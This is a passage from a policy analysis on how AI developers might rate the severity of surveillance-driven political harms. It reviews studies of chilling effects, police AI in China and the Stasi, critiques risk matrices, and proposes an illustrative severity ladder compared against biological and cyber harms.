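| Domestic security agencies, without outliers | 19%, not statistically significant | No significant change |
| Infrastructure | 2%, not statistically significant | No significant change |
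| All of English Wikipedia | 15% | Still rising |

Wikipedia as a whole lost readers that month, so Penney attributes only the extra 10 or 11 percentage points to surveillance. Even that may be too much, because articles on domestic security agencies, which he expected to be unaffected, fell by 19 per cent, only seven points less than the most sensitive articles. When he corrected for each month's figures tending to resemble the previous month's, the gap widened, with falls of 25 per cent for the most sensitive articles and 7 per cent for those on security agencies. But he fitted a separate model to each group, which is weaker evidence than a direct test of the difference between them. The Boston Marathon bombing in April 2013 may also have sent people to articles on terrorism shortly before the disclosures, so some of the fall may have been readers losing interest.

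The evidence that the chill lasted depends on excluding one of the 48 articles, the page on Hamas. With that page included, the articles kept gaining readers after the disclosures. Without it, monthly views went from growing by about 41,000 a month before the disclosures to shrinking by about 26,000 a month afterward. Penney had good reason to exclude the page, because wars in Gaza pushed its views to 1.2 million in July 2014, compared with about 72,000 in a typical month. He calls the effect possibly permanent, but his data end 14 months after the disclosures. The spike also suggests that fear of monitoring may not stop people from reading about a subject if they are interested enough.

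Penney also asked 415 people recruited online how they felt about the subjects of the articles. When asked how likely they were to avoid a topic if they knew the government was monitoring them, they averaged 2.62 on a scale from 1 to 5. Penney takes this as a sign of potential chilling, but it is slightly below the midpoint of 3.

The effect on searches was smaller. In *Government Surveillance and Internet Search Behavior*, Marthews and Tucker (2014) used Google data on 282 search terms in eleven countries and had people rate how sensitive each term was. Tucker had seen reasons to expect no change, such as a lack of public interest in the disclosures, according to her comments in *Catherine Tucker on Google Trends and NSA Surveillance* (Wittes, 2014). Penney cites a later version of the study, in which searches for privacy-sensitive terms fell by about 5 per cent. Americans searched less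 for terms that might interest their government. Priceonomics reports that they did not cut back on personally sensitive terms such as "gender reassignment", but users abroad did.

Google's figures show how popular a term is relative to other searches, not how many people typed it. A 5 per cent fall could mean that one person in twenty stopped searching for a subject entirely or that everyone searched for it slightly less. Those are different harms on a severity scale that measures both how grave a harm is and how many people it affects.

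People report a larger change in their own behaviour. In a survey by Pew Research Center (2015), 25 per cent of Americans who had heard of the surveillance programmes (22 per cent of all adults) said they had changed how they used technology "a great deal" or "somewhat". In the same group, 17 per cent said they had changed how they used search engines and 18 per cent how they used email. These answers don't contradict the 5 per cent, because someone who switches to a more private search engine can still search for the same subjects. But self-reports would be a poor basis for a severity level, since people can exaggerate their caution or forget it.

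### Keeping quiet in front of others

Political life depends more on what people are willing to say to one another than on what they read about terrorism in private. The communication researcher Elizabeth Stoycheff tested whether reminders of surveillance affect that willingness. She reminded about half of her participants that the NSA can collect data, then showed all of them an invented Facebook post about American airstrikes against Islamic State. She asked whether they would express an opinion on the subject and what they thought other Americans believed. Elektor's *Online Surveillance Has Chilling Effect, Study Finds* reports 255 participants, while a newspaper account quoted by Social Science Space (2016) reports 224.

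Stoycheff studied the spiral of silence, in which people who think they hold a minority view keep it to themselves and so make it look rarer than it is. The reminder strengthened this tendency in people who considered surveillance justified. *Mass Surveillance Has a "Chilling Effect" on Online Expression* (Fisher, 2016) reports that people who said they had "nothing to hide" held back minority opinions the most.

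This result fits poorly with the theory that surveillance silences people by making them fear punishment, since supporters of the monitoring should have had the least to fear. Penney's 2025 book, also called *Chilling Effects*, offers a better explanation. He argues that people who feel watched conform to what they think others expect of them, so they may keep talking but say more acceptable things. A regulator who counted posts or articles could miss this effect, because the total might stay the same while unpopular opinions disappeared.

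Stoycheff's experiment only measured what a few hundred people said they would do about an imaginary post, minutes after being reminded of surveillance. Surveys of people under continuous monitoring have a different weakness. In 2021, the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American campaign group, found that about six in ten students at schools with monitoring software said they did not share their true thoughts because of it. Those students had lived with the software, but the survey question suggested it as the cause.

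People may also get used to being watched. Chen and Zhan (2025) argue that monitoring in China makes people follow everyday rules more closely, but that the effect weakens as they learn how rarely they are punished. Their paper, *Does Digital Surveillance Boost Citizen Compliance?*, was still under review in late 2025. If they are right, a single measurement soon after a government installs a system would overstate the lasting harm.

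People might seem unaffected because they don't know how much they are monitored, as well as because they are used to it. In *Knowing Is Disturbing*, Guo and Kostka write that authoritarian governments hide most of their digital control from the public and use propaganda to make the rest seem normal. They used a survey experiment and 50 interviews to study how people react when they learn more. In *When Does Surveillance Trigger Resistance?*, Chen and Zhan (2025) similarly propose that reactions depend on how intrusive a measure is and on whether people know that the state means to control them, which they tested in two survey experiments with more than 2,000 respondents. If people are calm because they don't know about the monitoring, a leak could suddenly change their behaviour, as it did to some extent in 2013.

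### Interviews in Uganda and Zimbabwe

Population averages can also hide what happens to the few people an opposition depends on. The invented country's 200 organisers were one in 100,000 adults, so no national survey would have detected it if they had given up out of fear.

Murray, Fussey and colleagues (2023), in *The Chilling Effects of Surveillance and Human Rights*, interviewed people in Uganda and Zimbabwe and found that state surveillance had changed how they exercised their rights to free expression and assembly. Stevens, Fussey and Murray (2023), in *‘I started seeing shadows everywhere’*, give a fuller account of Zimbabwe, based on interviews with people the state had targeted. Surveillance had made these people trust one another less and made it harder for human rights defenders to organise.

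In both countries, digital monitoring accompanied older methods. Zimbabweans described both social media monitoring and human informers, and could not separate their effects. A study of East and Southern Africa summarised by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre found a similar combination of broad monitoring and targeted spyware against journalists, activists and opposition politicians.

The interviews are good evidence of how grave the harm can be, but they can't show how common it is. People who agree to talk about surveillance may have suffered more from it than most, or may be braver than those who refused. Most of the interviewees also had reason to fear arrest or violence, not only monitoring. Americans would have risked very little by reading the Wikipedia pages they avoided, which may be why the effects in the Snowden studies are so small. A severity level based on the American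 figures would understate the harm in a country where the police act on what they learn from surveillance.

### Police AI and unrest in China

China offers the best evidence on whether AI surveillance reduces open opposition. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) combined records of local unrest with records of government contracts. The unrest records, taken from news reports, cover 9,267 incidents between 2014 and 2020. About a quarter were protests, and the rest were public demands or threats. The contracts include some 28,000 that police and other security agencies signed with makers of facial recognition software.

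Local police bought more of this software in the three months after unrest, so a simple comparison would be misleading. The most restless places would also have the most AI, and it might look as if the AI had caused the unrest. Beraja and colleagues avoided this problem by using the weather, which police purchases can't affect. Certain conditions, such as the presence or absence of thunder, make unrest in one place more or less likely on days when people are protesting elsewhere in China. This let the economists test whether weather that favours unrest led to less of it in places where the police had already bought more AI.

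An increase of one standard deviation in a prefecture's stock of police AI reduced the number of extra incidents in such weather by about a quarter, for example from eight to six. Where the police had bought both the software and high-resolution cameras, the same increase reduced the effect of the weather by at least half. Cameras alone had no measurable effect, and neither did AI bought by banks, hospitals and schools.

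The camera result matters for a capability threshold because it suggests that the ability to identify people in the pictures did more to prevent unrest than the pictures themselves. A developer could test a model for that ability. But the study covered facial recognition software, and its data end before large language models became widely available. A model that reads messages might find organisers before they reach the street, which facial recognition can't do, and nobody has yet measured how this affects protest.

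The estimate is also less certain than it looks. In the basic version of the analysis it is statistically significant only at the 10 per cent level, although it passes the usual 5 per cent test once the economists account for differences in population. Police purchases, unlike the weather, are not random, so prefectures that bought AI may also have hired better officers or tried other ways of calming the public. Beraja and colleagues tested several such explanations, including police hiring and the career ambitions of local leaders, and none accounted for the result.

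Fewer incidents in a prefecture also do not show that the regime will last longer. Beraja and colleagues say they do not attribute China's political stability mainly to AI "(yet)", but they find a way its effect could grow. Two years after winning their first contract from police in an area with unrest, AI firms had produced about 49 per cent more software, and they became three times as likely to start exporting. A government that buys the technology to control its own population may therefore help to supply it to others.

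### Arrests and public services

The invented government used surveillance to arrest its actual opponents, and there is evidence that real governments do the same. *To Repress or to Co-opt?* (Xu 2020) starts from the problem that a dictator doesn't know who his opponents are. He can keep the whole population content with public services, which is expensive, or he can pay for surveillance and punish the few who are likely to rebel. Better surveillance should therefore lead to more targeted arrests and less spending on public services.

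Xu tested this in China, where counties acquired digital surveillance systems at different times. He compared changes in counties that had just installed a system with changes over the same period in counties that had not. Counties that installed one spent more on public security, arrested more political activists and provided fewer public goods. The main weakness is that counties may have received the systems early because officials already expected trouble, in which case arrests would have risen anyway.

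If Xu is right, surveillance also harms people who have no interest in politics. Someone who never criticises the government may get a worse school or clinic because officials no longer need to win her goodwill. This loss could be counted as economic damage, though it would be hard to tell from an ordinary budget cut.

*Preventing Collective Action Through Digital Surveillance* (Population Studies and Training Center, 2026) summarises the researcher Han Zhang's argument that dictators still need local police and neighbourhood workers to act on what cameras and social media monitoring find. In the past, dictators had little way of knowing whether these agents were patrolling and reporting. Technology now lets the government monitor its agents as well as its citizens, which Zhang calls a "two-layer panopticon", after the prison design in which inmates never know whether a guard is watching.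 A system that only checks whether police officers do their rounds could therefore strengthen a regime without collecting anything new about the public.

### Whether regimes with more surveillance last longer

The political scientists Erica Frantz, Andrea Kendall-Taylor and Joseph Wright made the main attempt to link digital repression to regime survival across countries. In a 2020 article in *Foreign Affairs*, they reported that 37 of the 91 dictatorships that had lasted more than a year collapsed between 2000 and 2017, and that the survivors had used more digital repression on average than those that fell. They also found that dictatorships with more digital repression faced a lower risk of protest.

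The measure combines social media monitoring with censorship and internet shutdowns, so it can't isolate the effect of surveillance. It also relies on experts' ratings, and an expert may rate a government as more capable because it has survived.

Regimes that buy surveillance tend to have more money, larger bureaucracies and more loyal police than those that do not, all of which help them survive. A dictator who expects to fall within a year also has little reason to order a system that takes three years to build. Both patterns would make surveillance look more effective than it is. But fear of an uprising can prompt governments to buy surveillance, as it did in Chinese prefectures, and this would make it look less effective than it is. Because these biases work in opposite directions, the true effect could be larger or smaller than a simple comparison suggests.

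With so few cases, even a perfect experiment could easily miss a real effect. If half of the 91 dictatorships had received surveillance systems at random, and the systems halved a dictatorship's yearly chance of collapse, roughly 25 of the 37 collapses would have occurred without the systems and 12 with them. Chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about one time in twenty, so the result would barely reach the usual threshold for statistical significance. A smaller effect would probably go undetected, though it could still keep governments that rule hundreds of millions of people in power for years longer.

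The figures don't support a fall as large as the one in the invented country, from 10 per cent to 2, but they don't rule one out for a particular government. A developer using the formula for index-years would have to choose the effect of surveillance on the reversal rate by judgement and show how much the answer changed with other choices.

### The fall of East Germany

East Germany is a counterexample to the claim that surveillance keeps regimes in power. In 1989 its secret police, the Stasi, had about 91,000 full-time staff and more than 170,000 informers in a country of about 16 million people. Together, that was roughly one for every 60 inhabitants. That June, the Stasi counted about 2,500 people active in opposition groups. On 9 October around 70,000 people marched through Leipzig, and a month later the government opened the Berlin Wall.

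The Stasi had enough information about its known opponents, but its files were useless once nobody was prepared to act on them, as Zhang's argument about local agents would suggest. Soviet tanks had put down an uprising in 1953, but in 1989 the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev would not send them again. Hungary had opened its border to Austria, so East Germans could leave in large numbers, and the officials in Leipzig decided against shooting.

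Surveillance may even have made the collapse more sudden. The economist Timur Kuran argued that East Germans had hidden their real opinions so well that neither they nor their rulers knew how many wanted change. Once a few thousand people marched safely, others learned that they were not alone. A chilling effect can make a government look more secure than it is. A future government might use AI to gauge opinion more accurately from private messages, where people may be more honest, unless people had learned to be careful there too.

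East Germany's collapse after forty years is strong evidence against the idea that dense surveillance makes a regime permanent, but it doesn't show that the Stasi was ineffective. A government with a 10 per cent chance of losing power each year would last forty years only about 1.5 per cent of the time, whereas one with a 2 per cent chance would do so about 45 per cent of the time. East Germany's survival for that long fits the lower figure much better. But the presence of Soviet troops explains it at least as well as the informers do, so the case is weak evidence on whether surveillance adds years to a regime.

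The Stasi's informers did harm that outlasted East Germany. Each district ran its own Stasi operation, and some recruited more heavily than others, so neighbouring counties on either side of a district border could have very different numbers of informers. *The Long-Term Costs of Government Surveillance* (2021), by the economists Andreas Lichter, Max Löffler and Sebastian Siegloch, compared such counties after reunification. Where there had been more informers, people trusted strangers and institutions less, earned less, faced more unemployment and were less likely to be self-employed.

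This is the best evidence that surveillance can do lasting damage, because the people compared were neighbours under the same national government and the effects persisted long after that government had gone. The main doubt is whether it applies to AI. Many Stasi informers were colleagues, friends or relatives of the people they reported on, and anyone who discovered this had good reason to trust others less. Software that reads messages doesn't involve that kind of betrayal, so people under digital surveillance might lose trust in their phones or the state but go on trusting their neighbours. They might also lose trust in their neighbours, since a model could watch everyone, while the Stasi had to choose whom to watch.

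### Surveillance in place of violence

A defender of surveillance can argue that it saves lives, because a government that knows who its opponents are doesn't need to fire into a crowd. For example, the Stasi relied increasingly on *Zersetzung* (decomposition) in the 1970s, when East Germany wanted a better reputation abroad. This meant spreading rumours about dissidents, ruining their careers and turning their friends against them. The political economists Sergei Guriev and Daniel Treisman have found that recent autocrats kill fewer political opponents than earlier ones did and depend more on manipulating information.

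On a scale based on deaths, fewer killings would count as an improvement, no matter how tight political control became. But an assessor who left out the lives saved would exaggerate the harm.

However, the evidence that surveillance generally reduces violence is weak. Frantz, Kendall-Taylor and Wright found that dictatorships that increased digital repression also tended to increase torture and killings of opponents. Xu found more arrests of activists where governments introduced digital surveillance. Surveillance may reduce indiscriminate violence against crowds while making it easier to find and hurt particular people. Which effect is larger probably depends on how many opponents the government finds and what it is willing to do to them.

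The total also depends on how long the regime lasts. Suppose that without surveillance, the invented government would kill 100 people a year and could expect to stay in power for 10 years, for a total of 1,000 deaths. If surveillance cut the killings to 10 a year but extended the government's expected rule to 50 years, the total would be 500. If it cut them only to 30 a year, the total would be 1,500, so more people would die even though each year was less violent. This assumes that the next government would kill no one. Because surveillance makes the government last five times as long in this example, it would have to reduce yearly killings by more than four-fifths to save lives overall.

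### Effects that could define a severity level

A developer can use the end of free elections to define a severity level without proving that surveillance causes it, because causes matter only for the capability threshold. The weak evidence on whether surveillance keeps regimes in power is a reason to be cautious about that threshold, but it doesn't justify leaving political harm off the scale.

An effect can define a severity level only if outsiders can recognise it and real surveillance has plausibly caused it. A brief fall in the reading of sensitive articles could define only a low level. The best estimates of the fall range from 5 to about 11 per cent and come from countries where readers faced little danger, and the effect may fade within months.

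Targeted arrests of activists are a better basis for a middle level, because Xu's study links them to digital surveillance and human rights groups can often count them. A lasting inability of journalists and activists to organise also belongs at a middle or high level, since the interviews in Uganda and Zimbabwe show how it happens. The level would need a description that an assessor could check, such as the closure of most independent organisations, because "a chilling effect" could mean anything from people avoiding a Wikipedia page to nobody in a country daring to hold a meeting.

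A loss of trust that lasts for decades after a regime falls would justify a higher severity rating for any case that involved a mass network of informers. That AI surveillance causes such a lasting loss is still a hypothesis. Keeping a regime in power longer is the gravest of these effects, but its size is the least certain, so a scale should not assign a fixed number of extra years to each unit of surveillance.

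### Early indicators

Several of the measurements in these studies could warn a developer before free elections end.

| Indicator | What a change might mean | Reason for caution |
|---|---|---|
| Readers of sensitive Wikipedia articles, compared with readers of other articles | People are avoiding risky subjects | Wars and attacks can move the figures more than fear does |
| Police contracts for AI software and cameras soon after unrest | The government wants to identify protesters | It can stop publishing its contracts |
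| Arrests of activists before a protest takes place | Surveillance is guiding repression | Some arrests are secret, and police may give other reasons |
| Security spending compared with spending on public services | Officials rely less on public goodwill | Budgets change for many reasons |
| Reports from journalists and activists that sources or members are withdrawing | The people on whom an opposition depends are afraid | Small groups, hard to compare between countries |

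Changes in police hiring could be a further sign. Beraja and colleagues found that Chinese police forces hired fewer people a year after buying AI, and that more of the new recruits worked at desks instead of on patrol. A force short of money might make the same change, so the change would be weak evidence unless the force had bought surveillance software first.

The number of protests would be a bad indicator by itself, because it falls when people are content but also when they are frightened or the police have arrested the organisers. A fall in protests alongside rising arrests and fewer readers of political articles is much harder to explain by contentment. An assessor would have to record all three before a government acquired a new system, to have a baseline for measuring any change.

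Developers can see something outside researchers can't, at least when a model runs on the developer's own servers: whether a customer has begun using it to link anonymous accounts to names or to rank people by their political opinions. Such use comes before people are arrested or stop speaking out, so it would give the earliest warning, but it would also be the hardest warning for anyone outside the company to check.

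## Whether one set of levels can cover surveillance, biological and cyber harms

A developer could use arrests of activists to define a severity level for surveillance, but it would still have to compare that level with its levels for pathogens and cyberattacks. People who ask for comparable levels may want a given level, in all three areas, to represent the same amount of harm, to have the same rank, or to require the same response.

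### Quantity, rank and response

If all harms at level 3 are equally bad, ten of one kind are as bad as ten of another, and a developer could use the levels to divide its budget between dangers. But setting levels this way requires a rate for converting between deaths and lost freedom, and the available rates differ too much to justify a single one.

Ranking harms is easier than measuring them. Someone who can't say how many deaths are as bad as a stolen election may still be sure the election is worse than a day without electricity in one city and less bad than a nuclear war. If people placed enough political harms between familiar disasters, they could agree on the order of the harms without agreeing on how bad each one is.

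Two harms can also require the same response when nobody has ranked them. A fire service may send three engines to a warehouse fire and three to a chemical spill without deciding which is worse. Similarly, OpenAI's High level requires the company to have safeguards in place before it releases a model that helps novices make known pathogens or one that automates cyberattacks, but OpenAI doesn't claim that the two harms are equally bad.

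*Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), published in November by the Beijing-based World Internet Conference, groups risks by the response they need. It considers how urgent a risk is and how widespread, long-lasting and reversible its consequences could be, but sets no numerical thresholds. It recommends quick containment for urgent harm that stays local, and long-term monitoring for widespread harm that builds up slowly. For harm that is urgent, widespread and hard to reverse, it recommends that developers test for dangerous capabilities before deployment and keep a way to shut the system down.

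Testing before deployment is a safer response to regime entrenchment than monitoring alone, even though entrenchment builds up slowly and so would seem to need only monitoring on this approach. A developer that only monitored could miss the early years, when countries are most likely to recover.

A response level can't also be used as a severity rating, though. If a government can download an open-weight model, a developer may achieve little by refusing to serve that government, but the harm is just as grave.

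### What ordinal levels allow

Most of the scales described so far are ordinal, meaning they rank outcomes without measuring how much worse one is than another. Level 4 is worse than level 3, but the step between them may be larger or smaller than the step from 1 to 2. An assessor can therefore label the levels with any numbers that keep them in order. The table shows the totals for the same harms under three sets of labels.

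| Labels for levels 1 to 4 | One level 4 harm and one level 2 harm | Two level 3 harms |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | 6 | 6 |
| 1, 5, 9, 10 | 15 | 18 |
| 1, 10, 100, 1,000 | 1,010 | 200 |

With the usual labels, the two cases are equally bad. The labels in the second and third rows also keep the levels in the right order, but in the second row the level 3 harms are worse, and in the third the combination with a level 4 harm is five times as bad. These differences come from the choice of labels rather than from the harms themselves.

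Adding a score for privacy to a score for deaths requires the further assumption that level 3 is equally bad in both columns. Mylius declined to claim this for the scale that the 2026 expert survey is based on.

Averages have a similar weakness. Saeri and colleagues reported nearly equal average severities for power centralization (3.47) and false information (3.44), but the experts gave power centralization an 18 per cent chance of a catastrophic outcome and false information 12.8 per cent. If a catastrophe is a thousand times as bad as a severe harm, rather than one step worse, power centralization is clearly the greater danger. Saeri and colleagues also published how the experts spread their probabilities across the five levels, and those figures don't depend on the labels.

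An assessor can safely say that one outcome is worse than another in the same column, report the median of several ratings, or count how many outcomes reached a given level. Relabeling the levels does not affect any of these results.

In *AI Harmonics*, Vei, Giudici and colleagues (2025) argue for ranking AI harms instead of giving them exact scores, because exact scores are often arbitrary and annotators rate the same incident differently. They ranked the harms in a public collection of AI incidents by severity, then calculated how unevenly each category was spread across the ranks, using a measure related to the Gini coefficient for income inequality. Political and physical harms were the most concentrated, and they conclude that both need urgent attention. The order of the categories stayed stable when they changed the severity ranking or added errors to the annotations.

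This supports treating political harm as a serious category, but it doesn't show that any particular political harm is as bad as a given number of deaths. Incident databases also largely miss chilling effects.

### How risk matrices misrank risks

Many organisations rank risks with a risk matrix, a grid with likelihood along one side and severity along the other, in which each cell has a priority such as low, medium or high. Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, showed mathematically that these grids can give a higher priority to the smaller of two risks. A typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of risks, in some cases less than 10 per cent.

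A risk matrix can give its lowest rating to the risk with the most expected deaths. Suppose a matrix has boundaries at a 50 per cent chance and at 5,000 deaths, and rates a risk high if it is above both, medium if it is above one and low if it is below both. A 40 per cent chance of 4,000 deaths is rated low, although it amounts to 1,600 expected deaths. A 5 per cent chance of 8,000 deaths and an 80 per cent chance of 500 deaths are both rated medium, although each amounts to 400 expected deaths.

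In this example, the more likely harms are milder. Cox called matrices "worse than useless" for risks with this pattern, because they can lead to worse decisions than chance would. The blog Eight to Late (2009), which explains his proof, adds that a wrong ranking is less likely if likelihood and severity are unrelated.

The more severe political harms are probably also the less likely ones. Many people are deterred from visiting a sensitive web page at some point, which is a minor harm, while permanent tyranny is unlikely but would be terrible. The arrest of a movement's organisers falls between the two in both likelihood and severity. A risk matrix could therefore rank such arrests below both, although they may be the harm that a developer could do most to prevent.

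Some designers of risk matrices number the classes upwards and others downwards, and this choice can also reverse a ranking. The finding comes from a review of 30 papers that recommended risk matrices, summarised by SPE, a society of petroleum engineers. Suppose two risks are scored on two five-point scales where 5 is the worst score. The first risk scores 4 and 2, and the second scores 3 and 3. Multiplying gives 8 and 9, so the second risk ranks as larger. If 1 is the worst score instead, the first risk scores 2 and 4, and the second still scores 3 and 3. The products are again 8 and 9, but a lower product now means a larger risk, so the first risk ranks as larger.

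A lack of data doesn't make the errors in risk matrices smaller, yet according to *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021), people recommend matrices especially when there is little or no data, as with political harm. *A Cautionary Note on Qualitative Risk Ranking of Homeland Security Threats* advises against relying mainly on verbal rankings, partly because they can hide when one risk is many times larger than another. Deaths alone range from a handful to billions in the risks that developers consider.

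If a developer publishes severity and likelihood separately, readers can see whether a medium rating means a common nuisance or a rare disaster.

### Describing the scenario and capping its probability

A developer can limit a risk without measuring its severity. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) recommends that every developer state the most risk it will accept, preferably as probability multiplied by severity. Where severity is hard to measure, the paper recommends describing the harmful scenario in words and setting a numerical cap on its probability. In its example, a developer accepts at most a 10 per cent chance per year that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure.

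For surveillance, a developer might accept no more than a 0.1 per cent chance per year that its model enables a government to end organised opposition, for ten years or longer, in a country of at least 10 million people. These figures are illustrative. An outsider could check most of this if "end organised opposition" meant that no party, trade union or newspaper independent of the government could operate openly. Checking whether the model enabled it is harder, because the outsider would have to show that the opposition would have survived without the model. At first, they would also have to forecast whether the suppression would last ten years, though V-Dem's finding that long declines rarely reverse gives some reason for choosing that length.

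The cap for surveillance, a yearly chance of 0.1 per cent, adds up to almost 10 per cent over a century. It is much higher than the limits in aviation and nuclear safety, which regulators had decades of engineering data to support. American aviation rules allow a failure that would prevent a safe landing no more than once in a billion flight hours. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) cites a British nuclear limit under which a yearly risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above one in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below one in a million. The surveillance cap is far stricter than Campos and colleagues' own example, a 10 per cent chance per year. That comes to 41 per cent over five years, whereas Saeri and colleagues write that many risk frameworks would treat a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe over that period as intolerable.

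Developers that use caps still have to compare harms. If a developer sets the same 0.1 per cent cap for a surveillance harm and for an outbreak that kills 5,000 people, it treats the two outcomes as equally unacceptable. If it caps the outbreak at 0.01 per cent, it judges that the outbreak matters more or is easier to prevent. But it makes this comparison openly, one pair of outcomes at a time, and doesn't have to claim that every entry in a row of a table is equally bad.

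Koessler and colleagues also point out that such limits tend to favour general welfare over individual liberties. For instance, a cap on the risk of ending all opposition in a large country would not protect 200 organisers in a country where the opposition survives. A developer could correct for this by adding stricter caps for the people most likely to be targeted. American oil and gas facilities already have to meet stricter limits for places such as schools, hospitals and prisons.

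### An illustrative ladder

Several scenarios of increasing severity would form a scale. No company, regulator or standards body has adopted the scale below, which combines elements of existing ones and uses four means of correction: elections, courts, the press and emigration.

| Level | People affected | Freedoms lost | Expected duration | Means of correction that still work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
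| 1, limited | Up to 100,000 | Privacy, but people still speak and organise | Up to 1 year | All four |
| 2, serious | 100,000 to 1 million | Some people give up lawful speech or association, or police arrest activists before they can protest | 1 to 5 years | Two or three |
| 3, severe | 1 million to 10 million | Most independent parties, newspapers and associations close | 5 to 25 years | One |
| 4, catastrophic | More than 10 million | Organised opposition ends, or the state detains people en masse without a fair trial | More than 25 years | None |

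An outcome belongs at the highest level that it reaches in at least three of the four columns. Applying this rule means counting columns rather than adding scores, so relabeling the levels doesn't change the result. The rule also keeps a country's size from determining the level. A harmless measure that affects 50 million people stays at level 1, while the loss of all freedom for a generation in a country of 300,000 still reaches level 4.

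The column for people affected corresponds to scope in the UN Guiding Principles. Leslie and colleagues do not distinguish between numbers above a million, so the ladder adds a higher band. An assessor would count everyone who loses a freedom, so if 200 organisers were arrested, the count would also include the people who would have joined them.

The freedoms are those V-Dem and ANV already assess, ordered to reflect the evidence on what surveillance does. Expected duration comes from the index-year formula. The five-year boundary matches the period in which most recoveries begin, but the 25-year boundary is just a round number for a generation.

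The last column is a practical version of irremediability. The Dutch guide assesses elected representatives and courts, and V-Dem includes the media in its index. None of the scales includes emigration, but the ladder does, because people who can leave escape part of the harm and because East Germans who left through Hungary in 1989 helped bring down their government.

This ladder has two main problems. Duration and correction overlap because a government without courts or elections to restrain it will probably last longer, so the same fact can count twice. The counting rule also assumes that 25 years without freedom belongs in the same row as 10 million people affected. The expert survey's scale deserves criticism for similar comparisons between columns, but here all four columns describe parts of one kind of harm.

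### Five cases

Three political cases test the severity levels. The first is a state that reads the messages of 20 million adults for a year, until a court stops it. The second is Xinjiang. The third is a state of 50 million people, 35 million of them adults, where monitoring has ended organised opposition. It still holds elections, but nobody can organise to contest them, and the courts and newspapers obey the government.

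The bulk collection is rated level 4 for the number of people but level 1 in every other column, so it is level 1 overall. It would rise to level 2 if some people gave up lawful speech and the court took three years to act.

Xinjiang reaches level 4 for freedoms lost, because of the mass detention, and for correction, because none of the four means could stop the campaign. Its duration is at least level 3, since many of the laws and policies that the UN office had criticised were still in place seven years after the detentions began. The case is therefore level 4 overall if all of the more than 11 million Uyghurs in the region count as affected, and level 3 if only the detainees do.

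The state of 50 million people is level 4 in every column if it has a 3 per cent chance of regaining its freedom each year, an average wait of 33 years. It would stay at level 4 even if people could emigrate freely. It would drop to level 3 only if they could emigrate freely and the yearly chance of recovery were also higher, for example 6 per cent, an average wait of 17 years.

The other two cases are an outbreak that kills 5,000 people and a cyberattack that costs $100 billion and kills nobody. The cyberattack would be enormous, given that *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) uses an estimate of about $500 billion for a year of cybercrime worldwide, with a range from $100 billion to $1 trillion.

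| Method | Bulk collection that a court stops | Xinjiang | State of 50 million without opposition | Outbreak, 5,000 deaths | Cyberattack, $100 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's 2025 definition of severe harm | Not severe | Severe if thousands suffered grave injury | Not severe | Severe | Not severe |
| Leslie and colleagues' points | 4 | 5 to 6 | 6 | 4.5 | No level for financial loss |
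| Expert survey's scale | 4 or 5 | 4 or 5 | 4 or 5 | 4 | 5 |
| Dutch class | B or C | C or D | D | D | E |
| Index-years | None | Few or none | 833 million | None | None |
| Money | No price | No price | $3 trillion to $10 trillion | $100 billion | $100 billion |
| Illustrative ladder | 1 | 3 or 4 | 4 | Not covered | Not covered |

The index-years assume a fall of 0.5 in the index and a 3 per cent reversal rate. The money row uses an average income of $10,000, the Chinese and Mexican prices for elections, and California's implied $20 million per death. It has no price for the bulk collection or Xinjiang because the choice experiments covered only elections. The table has no row for a ban because a developer can prohibit customers from causing any of the five harms without ranking them.

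Under OpenAI's definition, the outbreak is severe but the cyberattack isn't, because $100 billion falls short of "hundreds of billions". Under OpenAI's 2026 compliance framework, the attack exceeds the $1 billion threshold for a single incident. The state of 50 million people falls below the thresholds in both documents, provided the government rarely has to hurt anyone.

Under Leslie and colleagues' points system, the outbreak ranks below the state of 50 million people only if the assessor counts just the dead. If two million people also fell ill and the assessor counted them as affected, the outbreak and the state would both score 6.

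On the expert survey's scale, the privacy column has the most influence on the political cases. Without it, the bulk collection would fall to level 1 or 2, and the state of 50 million would be level 4 unless it amounted to lock-in. The cyberattack is at the bottom of level 5, and if it had cost $99 billion, it would have no level.

In the Dutch system, the state of 50 million people would be in class E, like the cyberattack, if its government had also ruined the police or the civil service.

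The money row depends most on the value assigned to a death. At California's rate, the outbreak and the cyberattack are equally bad. At the rate implied by OpenAI's older thresholds, the outbreak costs $500 billion and is five times as bad as the cyberattack, while at the expert survey's rate it costs $500 million. The loss in the state of 50 million people is larger than either unless freedom returns quickly. At the Chinese price, that loss is about $95 billion a year and would exceed the outbreak's highest figure after just over five years.

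Five of the methods can compare the state of 50 million with the outbreak. OpenAI's definition ranks the outbreak higher because it doesn't count lost freedom. Under the assumptions in the table, the other four rank the state at least as high. Their agreement is only weak evidence for that ranking, because the people who designed the scales may share the same intuitions.

Another way to test the ranking is to take one citizen's point of view. The outbreak's 5,000 deaths are one for every 10,000 people in a country of 50 million. Someone who would accept a one-in-10,000 risk of dying to avoid 33 years under such a government considers those years worse than the outbreak. Many protesters have accepted higher risks for only a chance of success. But protesters are unusually committed, and a person with no interest in politics might refuse.

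The methods differ on whether the state of 50 million is worse than the cyberattack. The Dutch guide ranks the attack higher, the money row ranks the state higher, and the survey's scale may put both at the same level. A developer could still require its strictest response for both without ranking them.

If levels are matched by the response they call for, a developer might require safeguards before release for level 3 on the ladder, as OpenAI does for High, and safeguards during development for level 4, as OpenAI does for Critical. The developer would then respond more strictly to the danger of the state without opposition than to the danger of an outbreak with 5,000 deaths, because OpenAI's Critical level for biology involves millions of deaths. The developer would have to defend that difference in public.

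### From a level to a capability threshold

Neither the ladder nor the other methods describe what a model can do. Koessler and colleagues recommend that a company first decide how much risk is acceptable, then use that limit to help set capability thresholds. They suggest relying mainly on the thresholds for release decisions because direct estimates of AI risk are still unreliable.

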